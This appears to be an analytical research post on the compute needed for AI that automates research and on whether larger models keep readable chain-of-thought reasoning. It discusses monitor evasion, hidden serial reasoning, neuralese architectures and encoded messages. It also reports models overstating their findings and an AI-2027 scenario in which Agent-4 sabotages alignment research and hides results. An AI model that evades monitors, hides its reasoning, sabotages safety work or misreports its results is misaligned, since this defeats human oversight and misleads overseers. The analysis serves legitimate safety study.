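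However, the later models may have improved over a range where progress is unusually easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 models and 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 all have horizons in this flat region, and the extrapolation must start from its upper edge. The exponent was only 0.40 from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, where horizons were below the flat region. If that exponent applied again beyond 30 minutes, the requirement would be about 10^31 FLOP. The same six data points can therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 400.

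Errors in the human times matter less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With the target fixed at 160 hours, that shift would change the required compute about fourfold.

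The assumed ratio of five between the 50% and 80% time horizons already looks too small for at least some recent models. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% reliability and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 14. The true ratio may be lower, because long horizons are measured poorly.

The 160-hour threshold is also disputed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, lowered his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. His estimate is for the automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone at which a lab would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. On the six-point line, a horizon of one working year means 4×10^31 FLOP. Kokotajlo expected the milestone by mid-2028 without a run anywhere near that size, because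 he expected algorithms to improve and horizons to grow faster than the line allows.

### Better algorithms count as compute

The six models differ in more than size, because researchers found better architectures, data and training methods in the six years between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5. But the line shows the whole 900-fold gain in horizon as an effect of compute.

Suppose that the horizon T depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and an algorithmic multiplier A:

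T ∝ (A × C)^γ

If algorithmic efficiency A happened to grow with compute C as C^k, a line fitted to compute alone has the exponent γ(1 + k). Epoch AI's central estimate is that algorithms improve 3x a year. At that rate, A grew about 730-fold over the six years. This gives k ≈ 0.57 and γ ≈ 0.37, compared with an exponent of 0.59 for the end-point line.

The extrapolation therefore implicitly assumes that every tenfold increase in compute will again come with algorithms that are 3.7 times better. Its 1,700-fold increase in compute comes with a 70-fold gain from algorithms, or about four years of progress. That is consistent if compute keeps growing as fast as it did from 2019 to 2025. If compute growth slows and algorithmic progress doesn't, the run will happen later, with better algorithms than the extrapolation assumes, and won't need to be as large. In an extreme case, if the run happened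 in 2035, ten years of progress at 3x a year would reduce the requirement to about 4×10^26 FLOP, less than GPT-6 Astra used. That figure isn't credible, but it shows how badly the method can overstate the requirement when it is combined with a forecast of slow compute growth, as it is in the pessimistic argument.

The bias is in the opposite direction if the question is what today's methods could do at a larger scale. With early-2025 algorithms, the same formula gives 2.4×10^31 FLOP.

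The next table shows how the requirement falls if algorithms keep improving 3x a year. It uses two values of γ, the 0.37 derived above and 0.454, which comes from experiments on models of different sizes trained with the same methods. The last column repeats Nesov's projection of the largest pretraining run at 8-bit precision.

| Start of year | Required, γ = 0.37 | Required, γ = 0.454 | Projected largest run that year |
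|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3×10^30 | 3×10^29 | 6×10^27 |
| 2028 | 9×10^29 | 1.2×10^29 | 2×10^28 |
| 2029 | 3×10^29 | 4×10^28 | 8×10^28 |
| 2030 | 10^29 | 1.3×10^28 | 10^29 |
| 2031 | 3×10^28 | 4×10^27 | 2.2×10^29 |

The projected run first exceeds the required compute in 2029 or 2030, or about a year later if algorithms improve only 2x a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range. The table still uses the threshold of 160 hours, the factor of five and the RL ceiling of 20, so it has all the problems of those assumptions. But it suggests that a run of 10^29 FLOP in 2030 is much more likely to be enough than the original 26% implies, and that a run a few times smaller might be enough too.

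### Whether algorithms would slow down too

This more hopeful result requires algorithms to keep improving when compute growth slows. There is a serious argument that they wouldn't, because researchers discover better methods by running experiments, which take compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this idea. The horizon depends on effective compute, as above. The pace of algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute E and on how hard new ideas have become to find:

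dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, then

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

So halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. The reduction in algorithmic progress comes with it automatically.

They tested the model's claim that the horizon follows a power law in compute when algorithms stay the same, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains language models of several sizes trained in much the same way. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, with an average slope of 0.454, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. Most of the horizons were converted from other benchmarks, and they consider the evidence consistent with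 the theory but not decisive. Combining the slope with METR's data gave an estimate of algorithmic progress of 3.5x a year, close to Epoch AI's, though the interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

Under OpenAI's own spending forecast from September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

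Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. In an appendix, they estimate that adding human researchers to the model would change their result little, because halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But they also assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI speeds up progress by doing the research itself, without more hardware, so anyone who uses the paper to argue that superhuman AI is far away is assuming part of the conclusion.

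The model's starting point is also out of date, because it used a seven-month doubling time and horizons have since grown much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 revision, puts recent growth at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. It attributes the change to RL and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute. A one-off boost like this would be compatible with the model, which describes only steady growth.

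### Checks against newer models

Claude Mythos Preview is the first real test of the extrapolation, because METR evaluated it after the estimate was published. If pretraining took 1.3×10^27 FLOP, the high end of outside guesses, the end-point line gives a base horizon of about 90 minutes. RL would multiply this by 6.5 to 20, and dividing by five to convert to an 80% horizon gives 2 to 6 hours. METR measured an 80% horizon of 186 minutes, well within that range.

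The test is easy to pass because the range is wide and nobody outside Anthropic knows the compute. With the low guess of 5×10^26 FLOP and the least-squares line, the method gives 0.7 to 2.1 hours, and Mythos would already have exceeded the supposed ceiling. Even the favourable result covers little of the distance to 6.6×10^29 FLOP, which is 500 times the high guess.

By September the method was probably failing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a reconstruction that converts leading models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. It gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, while the method allows at most about 6 hours for a model of 1.3×10^27 FLOP. Going from 26.7 to 160 hours is a sixfold increase, which at the old slope would take about 20 times as much compute, or roughly 2.6×10^28 FLOP,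 a quarter of 10^29.

The reconstruction may well be too high. The time rises from 186 minutes in spring to 26.7 hours in September, nearly a ninefold increase in about five months. Doubling every four months would have given about 7 hours, and with that as the starting point, the requirement is still around 2×10^29 FLOP.

Naam mainly argues that none of these horizons describe real work. Internal data from OpenAI and Google imply 80% horizons on their own research tasks that are 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark-based estimates for the same models. OpenAI's horizon was about 12 minutes in September. METR expected such a gap because its tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. If the 160-hour threshold should apply to real work, a 33-fold gap raises the compute requirement on the six-point line about 300-fold,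 far beyond any projected run.

But this comparison probably exaggerates the gap. People sometimes delegate impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. If one task in ten is impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which sharply lowers the 80% horizon even for a very capable model. Agents' success rate at OpenAI also falls slowly as tasks get longer. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon on real research is therefore perhaps two hours, which is far below the benchmark figure but far above 12 minutes.

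METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models' ability on checkable tasks is still growing exponentially, but that they remain weaker at work that needs judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

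### Forecasts that don't start from the size of a run

The AI Futures Project has a more elaborate model of when AI will automate coding and research. It uses effective compute, so progress can come from larger runs or better algorithms, and no particular run is necessary.

The model requires an assumption about how much effective compute the automated coder needs, which was originally inferred from time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two large weaknesses of that method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how much faster than exponentially the horizon will grow as effective compute increases, and the growth rate assumed can change the forecast enormously. Both criticisms apply equally to the October 2025 extrapolation.

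In August 2026 they added two other methods. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. If uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, the wait is

doubling time × log2[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x for the automated coder. That gives 5 × log2(19) ≈ 21 months, or spring 2028. The current uplift is uncertain. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which is probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4x in April 2026. The 20x target is also a judgement, but it is easier to reason about than a time horizon because it describes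 the milestone more directly.

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. By spring, these had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

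The largest change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on an internal version of the ECI since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, although other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of the extra speed came from AI doing research by October 2026.

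If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this milestone as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's finding, gives a median of February 2027.

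These dates come well before anyone projects a run of 10^29 FLOP. If the forecasts are right, the first superhuman researcher will need at most a fifth of that, the size of the largest pretraining run Nesov projects for 2028. But the forecasts cover any AI, whether or not it reasons in text. In the AI 2027 scenario, the systems that take over research reason in neuralese rather than text.

METR's finding also affects the estimate of how much compute is needed. The AI Futures Project treats the ECI as rising linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose that algorithms used to improve 3x a year, and that training compute grew 3x to 4x a year then and still does. For effective compute to grow 1.9 times as fast on this log scale, algorithms must now be improving 20x to 30x a year, which means the compute needed for any given ability is falling by the same factor. At that rate, the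 size of the run would be almost irrelevant within two or three years. The rate may not last, since part of it probably comes from RL and the index consists mostly of tests with checkable answers.

Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including the details on training compute. METR calls its 80% figure a guess. A forecast that moves by a year or more because of one report about one company could easily move back.

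Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with fixed compute. A speed-up of about 2x from extra labour is hard to reconcile with the view that compute for experiments already limits everything, and Whitfill and colleagues assume something close to that view. Compute could still become the limit later. Some algorithmic gains may also appear only in larger training runs. If most do, a world without very large runs would also have slower algorithmic progress, and the falling requirements in the table above would level off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR has so far observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, which is some evidence against this.

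### What current models can do in research

Models trained with about 1% of 10^29 FLOP already do some work that few people can do. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes how its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. AI also writes most of the code at the leading labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

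Results on inventing new methods are much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Their write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

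This is only one task, and the human method was presumably chosen because it worked when many others didn't. A typical researcher given the same budget might also have failed to match it. Still, the models that failed were among the strongest available a few months earlier, and METR's staff found the same weakness when they asked models to design evaluations.

The difference between the two sets of results seems to come mainly from how easily someone can check the work, which also limits what developers can teach with RL. A computer can often verify a proof, but finding out whether a training method is better takes expensive experiments. A lab can partly compensate for AI's poor judgement by having it try hundreds of ideas and letting people choose among the results. This may be how Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed while models were still poor at inventing methods.

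Models' weakness on work that can't be quickly tested matters more for the slowdown plan, because much of alignment research is work of this kind. No published trend relates training compute to the judgement such work requires. A run well below 10^29 FLOP might produce a model with a time horizon of 160 hours on checkable software tasks, but developers might still be unable to rely on it for alignment research.

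## Whether larger models keep reasoning in readable text

On long research tasks, larger models will probably still have to write out most of their reasoning, as long as developers keep the present architecture. But models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the largest so far, is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The slowdown plan depends on models reasoning in readable text, and a training run of 10^29 FLOP would therefore somewhat weaken that property. A change of architecture could weaken it much more, at any scale.

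### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another before the model writes its next token.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to count these steps, down to single operations such as additions. Summing n numbers takes about log₂(n) steps, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. For a standard transformer, the number of steps in one pass is roughly

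L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ s + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the number of values in each internal vector and s the length of the text in tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a limit of 131,072 tokens, which gives 126 × (56 + 17 + 17), or about 11,000 steps.

A model can get around this limit by writing. Each token it writes becomes an input to the bottom layer on the next pass, so the calculation can continue from there. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens allows over 100 million sequential steps, but the model has to write a token of text about every 11,000 steps.

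The model also stores internal vectors from earlier tokens and can look them up later. But each layer can look up only what lower layers produced, so a result from the top layer can't get back to the bottom this way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that it can get back only through the written text. The paper's co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and its subtitle describes the chance to monitor this text as "new and fragile".

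A token of text can also carry far less information than one of the model's internal vectors. Llama 3.1 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a token carries at most log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits. An internal vector in the 405B model holds 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 262,000 bits, roughly 15,000 times as much. Both bit counts are upper limits, since much of any text is predictable and a vector surely holds far less useful information than its full capacity.

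Models that reason in text mostly use words with their ordinary meanings, though they could in principle use them as a private code. This is because they learned those meanings from human text in pretraining, and later training only weakly pushes them to use words differently. Choosing a token is a discrete step, so the training algorithm can't send gradients back through it to fine-tune the message. RL can only reward attempts that the model has already written, and most of these stay close to ordinary language.

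Neuralese would remove both constraints. If a model fed its final vector straight into the next pass, it would keep all the information it now loses by choosing a single token, and training could tune the vectors directly for whatever helps the next step. The vectors would not have to correspond to human words, and the model could reason for thousands of passes without writing any text.

### Which danger grows with the size of the run

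Readable reasoning could disappear because bigger models don't need to write out as much of their reasoning, because RL changes how they write, or because developers let them reason in vectors instead of text. Only the first of these follows directly from a larger training run.

Among open models, Redwood Research finds that depth, the number of steps in one pass, grows roughly as the fourth root of active parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, active parameters grow as the square root of training compute, so depth grows as compute to the power 1/8. A run of 10^29 FLOP would use about 100 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's, so the model would have

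100^(1/8) ≈ 1.8

times the depth. This is slow growth. Doubling the depth takes 256 times as much compute, or three to four years at 5x a year.

The length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning seems to grow faster than the model's depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled that length. At that rate, a model 1.8 times as deep could do tasks about 4.6 times as long. The author, who worked on those experiments, isn't very confident in the 1.3 figure because the deeper models also differed in other ways.

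The amount of RL will probably grow with the size of the run, though it doesn't have to. A developer short of training text has good reason to spend half of a 10^29 FLOP run on RL, and the model's language would then undergo far more RL than any previous model's.

Architecture matters more than either, and a small model can change architecture as easily as a large one.

| Change | Unreadable steps between tokens |
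|---|---|
| 100 times Astra's compute, ordinary transformer | 1.8 times as many |
| From GPT-4 to 10^29 FLOP, ordinary transformer | 2.9 times as many |
| Running the whole stack twice for each token | 2 times as many |
| Reasoning in vectors for 1,000 passes | 1,000 times as many |

Nobody knows how much depth a model can have and still count as reasoning in text. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a limit of 100,000 sequential operations between words. By his coarser count, GPT-3 takes about 400. If depth grows as the 1/8 power of training compute, a model trained with 10^29 FLOP would take about 2,000, a fiftieth of his limit. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) objects that a limit on depth restricts what a model can compute only if the limit is very low. The measurements of Astra suggest that his concern is justified.

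### How much models can do without writing

Researchers measure this by switching off a model's written reasoning and requiring an immediate answer. This gives a "no-CoT" (no chain of thought) version of METR's 50% time horizon.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, competition mathematics | 30.9 minutes | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.6 minutes |
| 31 benchmarks with one-token answers | about 19 minutes (8 minutes to 1 hour) | GPT-5.5: 3.0 minutes |
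| Questions that chain several facts | 4 to 5 steps | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2 to 3 steps |
| Long chains of arithmetic | 3 to 4 times as long | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The AISI figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Before Astra, the horizon had been doubling about once a year, according to Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. At that pace, the increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, which came in one release, would have taken about three years. AISI warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

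The benchmark estimate has a different weakness, which is that it rests on very few failures. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks assembled in *Think Fast*, a 2026 study, and the fitted curve gives a horizon of 2.5 hours with almost no upper limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* therefore adds ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumes that Astra would fail all of them, which lowers the estimate to 19 minutes. A commenter objects that Astra might well succeed on about half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and would say only that the horizon is probably more than 8 minutes.

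Astra's horizon also varies widely between tasks. It is about 24 minutes on competition mathematics but 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle. At 80% reliability, the overall horizon is only about a minute and a half, even with the imaginary benchmarks included.

Subramani wrote 24 new questions to avoid contamination and collected 540 answers from each model. To answer one of them, a model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. When the question identified Belgrade only by its place on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When the model also had to work out the river from Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy was 20%. A person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so a 30-minute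 horizon on mathematics doesn't carry over to every kind of task.

*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a test of purely sequential work, in which models updated four variables through a long list of random calculations. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as Sol could. Some of that advantage came from statistical shortcuts, but in versions of the test designed to block them, Astra still led every other model by a factor of about three.

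Text can help a model even when it contains no reasoning. In the benchmark study, adding 500 meaningless counting tokens after each question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12 percentage points. The extra tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel, though they don't add layers to it. A long chain of thought therefore may not show the reasoning that produced the answer.

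If a run of 10^29 FLOP made Astra's horizon 4.6 times longer, the horizon would be roughly 1.5 to 2.5 hours. If it instead doubled every year from Astra's level, it would reach 3 to 6 hours by early 2030. Both are far short of the 160-hour tasks that a superhuman coder would have to complete, so the model would still need to write a great deal to do its job, but it might form a bad intention without writing much. Commenters on the benchmark estimate disagree about whether even an hour of hidden thought is dangerous. One thinks it is plenty of time to decide to look for a way out, and another thinks it is too little to plan anything ambitious.

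### What the written reasoning reveals

OpenAI measures monitorability by giving one model a task and asking a second model, the monitor, about what the first one did. In some tests, OpenAI adds a hint to the task and the monitor has to tell whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps led to a solution, or whether the model cheated on a coding problem. The score combines how often the monitor catches the behaviour and how often it avoids false alarms. OpenAI repeats the tests with monitors that see the chain of thought, the model's actions, or both.

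Monitors generally do better when a model writes more. Those that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. The gap was especially large at the medium reasoning setting because Astra wrote much less, often little or nothing. When Astra wrote at length, most of the gap closed, but it remained in two sets of tests. In one of them, on health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra wrote what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of this to quirks in the tests.

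These results suggest a trade-off for very large training runs, because a larger model can reach the same answer with less written reasoning, which leaves the monitor less text to check. A developer could recover some of that text by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, or by making the large model write more than it needs to, but either would make every request more expensive.

AISI found that people can still generally follow Astra's reasoning, although it is more compressed than Sol's or GPT-5.5's and contains more phrases with unclear meanings. There is preliminary evidence that it gets harder to read late in long tasks.

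Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI tested this on over 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, the success rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for Sol, and 60.9% for Astra. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to do so without being asked, which makes the text weaker evidence of what the model is doing. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but saw no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required.

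Astra's control over its reasoning increased during RL, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise the chain of thought to any significant degree, and quite confident that the architecture didn't cause the increase. It notes that the increase accompanied Astra's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning.

If monitorability fell because Astra is more capable, a 10^29 FLOP model would probably be even harder to monitor, whatever its design. If Astra's architecture is responsible, developers could keep reasoning readable by choosing a different one. Subramani finds OpenAI's explanation unconvincing, arguing that something specific must allow the extra hidden steps. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear but thinks greater depth may have contributed significantly.

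Some evidence suggests that developers can reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that makes chains of thought more informative to monitors, even in models whose monitorability had already fallen. The paper distinguishes text that lacks the relevant information, text that contains it in a form nobody can follow, and clear text that the monitor misjudges. Missing information is the most serious problem because a better monitor can't recover it. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training, particularly as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

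### Architectures that reason internally

Coconut, which Meta researchers published in 2024, is the standard example of neuralese. The model feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a word. This makes training slow, because Coconut has to compute each vector before it can start on the next. An ordinary model can learn from every token of a passage at once, since the whole text already exists.

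Most later work has used looped transformers, a milder design in which the model runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. The article on Astra's architecture includes a survey of this work. Huginn, a 2025 model with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 after training. Ouro, also from 2025, used four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, used two. If that pattern holds, a few loops may be the efficient choice at scale, and they would add only modest hidden depth. The survey is weak evidence, though, because an AI model wrote it and the article's author hadn't read most of the papers.

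The reported gains from looping vary widely. In one experiment, running a block of layers twice was equivalent to having 1.38 times as many parameters. A commenter estimates that Loopie computes about 30% faster, mainly because it uses memory better. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. The smaller gains seem more plausible for large models, but even a 30% speed-up would save about $3 billion on a training run whose hardware costs $14 billion to rent.

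Developers may not have to decide before the run whether to build a looped model. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) reports that converting three ordinary models of about a billion parameters into looped ones improved their reasoning. The paper treats the conversion as a simple addition to the end of training. If it also works on much larger models, a developer could train an ordinary transformer with 10^29 FLOP and add the loops later.

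The growth of RL also makes recurrence more attractive. In pretraining, recurrence gives up much of the advantage of processing a whole passage at once. That loss is smaller in RL, because the model has to write its attempts one token at a time anyway.

Several designs from 2026 go further than looping. The full-bandwidth transformer passes vectors from one token to the next alongside the written text, so a model could write a readable chain of thought while doing much of its reasoning in the vectors. Abstract chain of thought gives the model extra tokens that have no meaning in any human language. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma revises many words at once and carries vectors from each round of revision to the next, though the company's researchers say they can often work out what the vectors mean.

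### What OpenAI has said about Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a frontier lab using one of these designs. Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that part of the model is a looped transformer. OpenAI researchers criticised the report for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra and the company's other frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

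That is about what one would expect without loops, since Astra took roughly 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, and 50^(1/8) is 1.6. Raschka similarly argues in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that making a model larger would also let it do more of its work before writing. If Pachocki's figure is right, total depth alone can't easily explain why Astra is so much better than Sol at working without text. Subramani suggests that looping may be unusually good for hidden reasoning because each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers.

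Pachocki's statement also leaves open a question raised by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who asks whether the number of loops is a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now but could easily turn up. An ordinary transformer has no such setting, so making one deeper requires a new pretraining run.

A limit on loops per token might also fail to limit hidden reasoning over a whole text. To save memory, Huginn can reuse the space where it stores vectors from earlier loops. With ten loops and space for five, the sixth loop overwrites the result of the first. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop can read what the previous token's sixth loop produced. Hidden reasoning could therefore continue from token to token for as long as the model kept writing, whatever words it wrote. A commenter doubts that OpenAI uses this scheme, because that would make the company's public statements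 close to lies. Neither the company nor its critics have published enough about Astra's design to show whether Astra does.

There is no public evidence that any frontier lab's main model uses full neuralese, with vectors replacing the written chain of thought.

### A durable by-product or a passing phase

The reasons to expect larger models to keep reasoning in readable text are mostly economic. Ordinary transformers are efficient to pretrain because they can process a whole text at once, and human text gives them a ready-made language to think in. Their depth grows slowly, while the tasks people want them to do are quickly getting longer, so they need written intermediate steps as much as ever. Developers also benefit from being able to read these steps. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to find out what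 had happened.

Others think models are already moving away from readable reasoning. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Mowshowitz says it is very likely that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring won't do what labs now rely on it for. Pachocki also expects monitoring to get harder, for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Competition gives companies another reason to move away from readable text. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects a company's work, since rivals can't train their models on it.

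These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different kinds of reasoning. A model trained with 10^29 FLOP would probably still leave a long written trace when doing a month-long research project. After Astra, it is much more doubtful that the trace would include the few short thoughts that matter most for safety, such as a decision to do the work badly. The slowdown plan needs both the long trace and a written record of those short thoughts.

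Developers can still influence the outcome. A company can calculate depth before it starts training, which would make depth a practical basis for an agreement between labs, though Astra shows that a limit on depth wouldn't be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of the company's research. OpenAI also says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but its September system card doesn't specify the limit.

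## What this means for scenarios in which AI development slows down

The most detailed version of the slowdown plan is one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors. In it, a company gives up its best AI, whose reasoning people can't read, and builds a weaker one that reasons in English to work out how to make later systems safe. This takes only about six months, so the weaker AI has to be far better at research than people from the start. In 2026, Kokotajlo's team proposed a slowdown lasting ten years, for which less capable models could be enough. But limiting compute to slow development could push developers towards models whose reasoning people can't read.

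### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

In the story, a company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any person and reasons in neuralese. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, and in October 2027 a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. The team then questions isolated copies of Agent-4, which contradict each other because they can't coordinate their answers. It turns out that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret a neural network's internal workings and was hiding the results so that it could align its successor to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

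The company then builds Safer-1. According to a footnote to *AI 2027*, the team starts from the pretraining of an older model, Agent-2, and makes the new model think in English instead of neuralese. The team never rewards the model for thoughts that look nice, and it adds paraphrasers, which reword the reasoning so that the model can't hide messages in its choice of words. For large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out. Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training is much the same as Agent-4's, but people can follow its reasoning, so they would soon notice any serious plotting.

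The team uses Safer-1 to study alignment. It tries different training environments and reads the chain of thought to see which of the intended goals the model has adopted. This leads to a better training method and to Safer-2, which is both aligned and readable. Safer-3 returns to an advanced architecture like Agent-4's, with reasoning that Safer-2 can follow but people can't. From then on, each model oversees the next.

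| Model | Date in the story | Speed-up of AI research | Who can follow its reasoning | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50x, later 70x | no person or older model | no |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20x | people | no |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | more than Safer-1 | people | yes |
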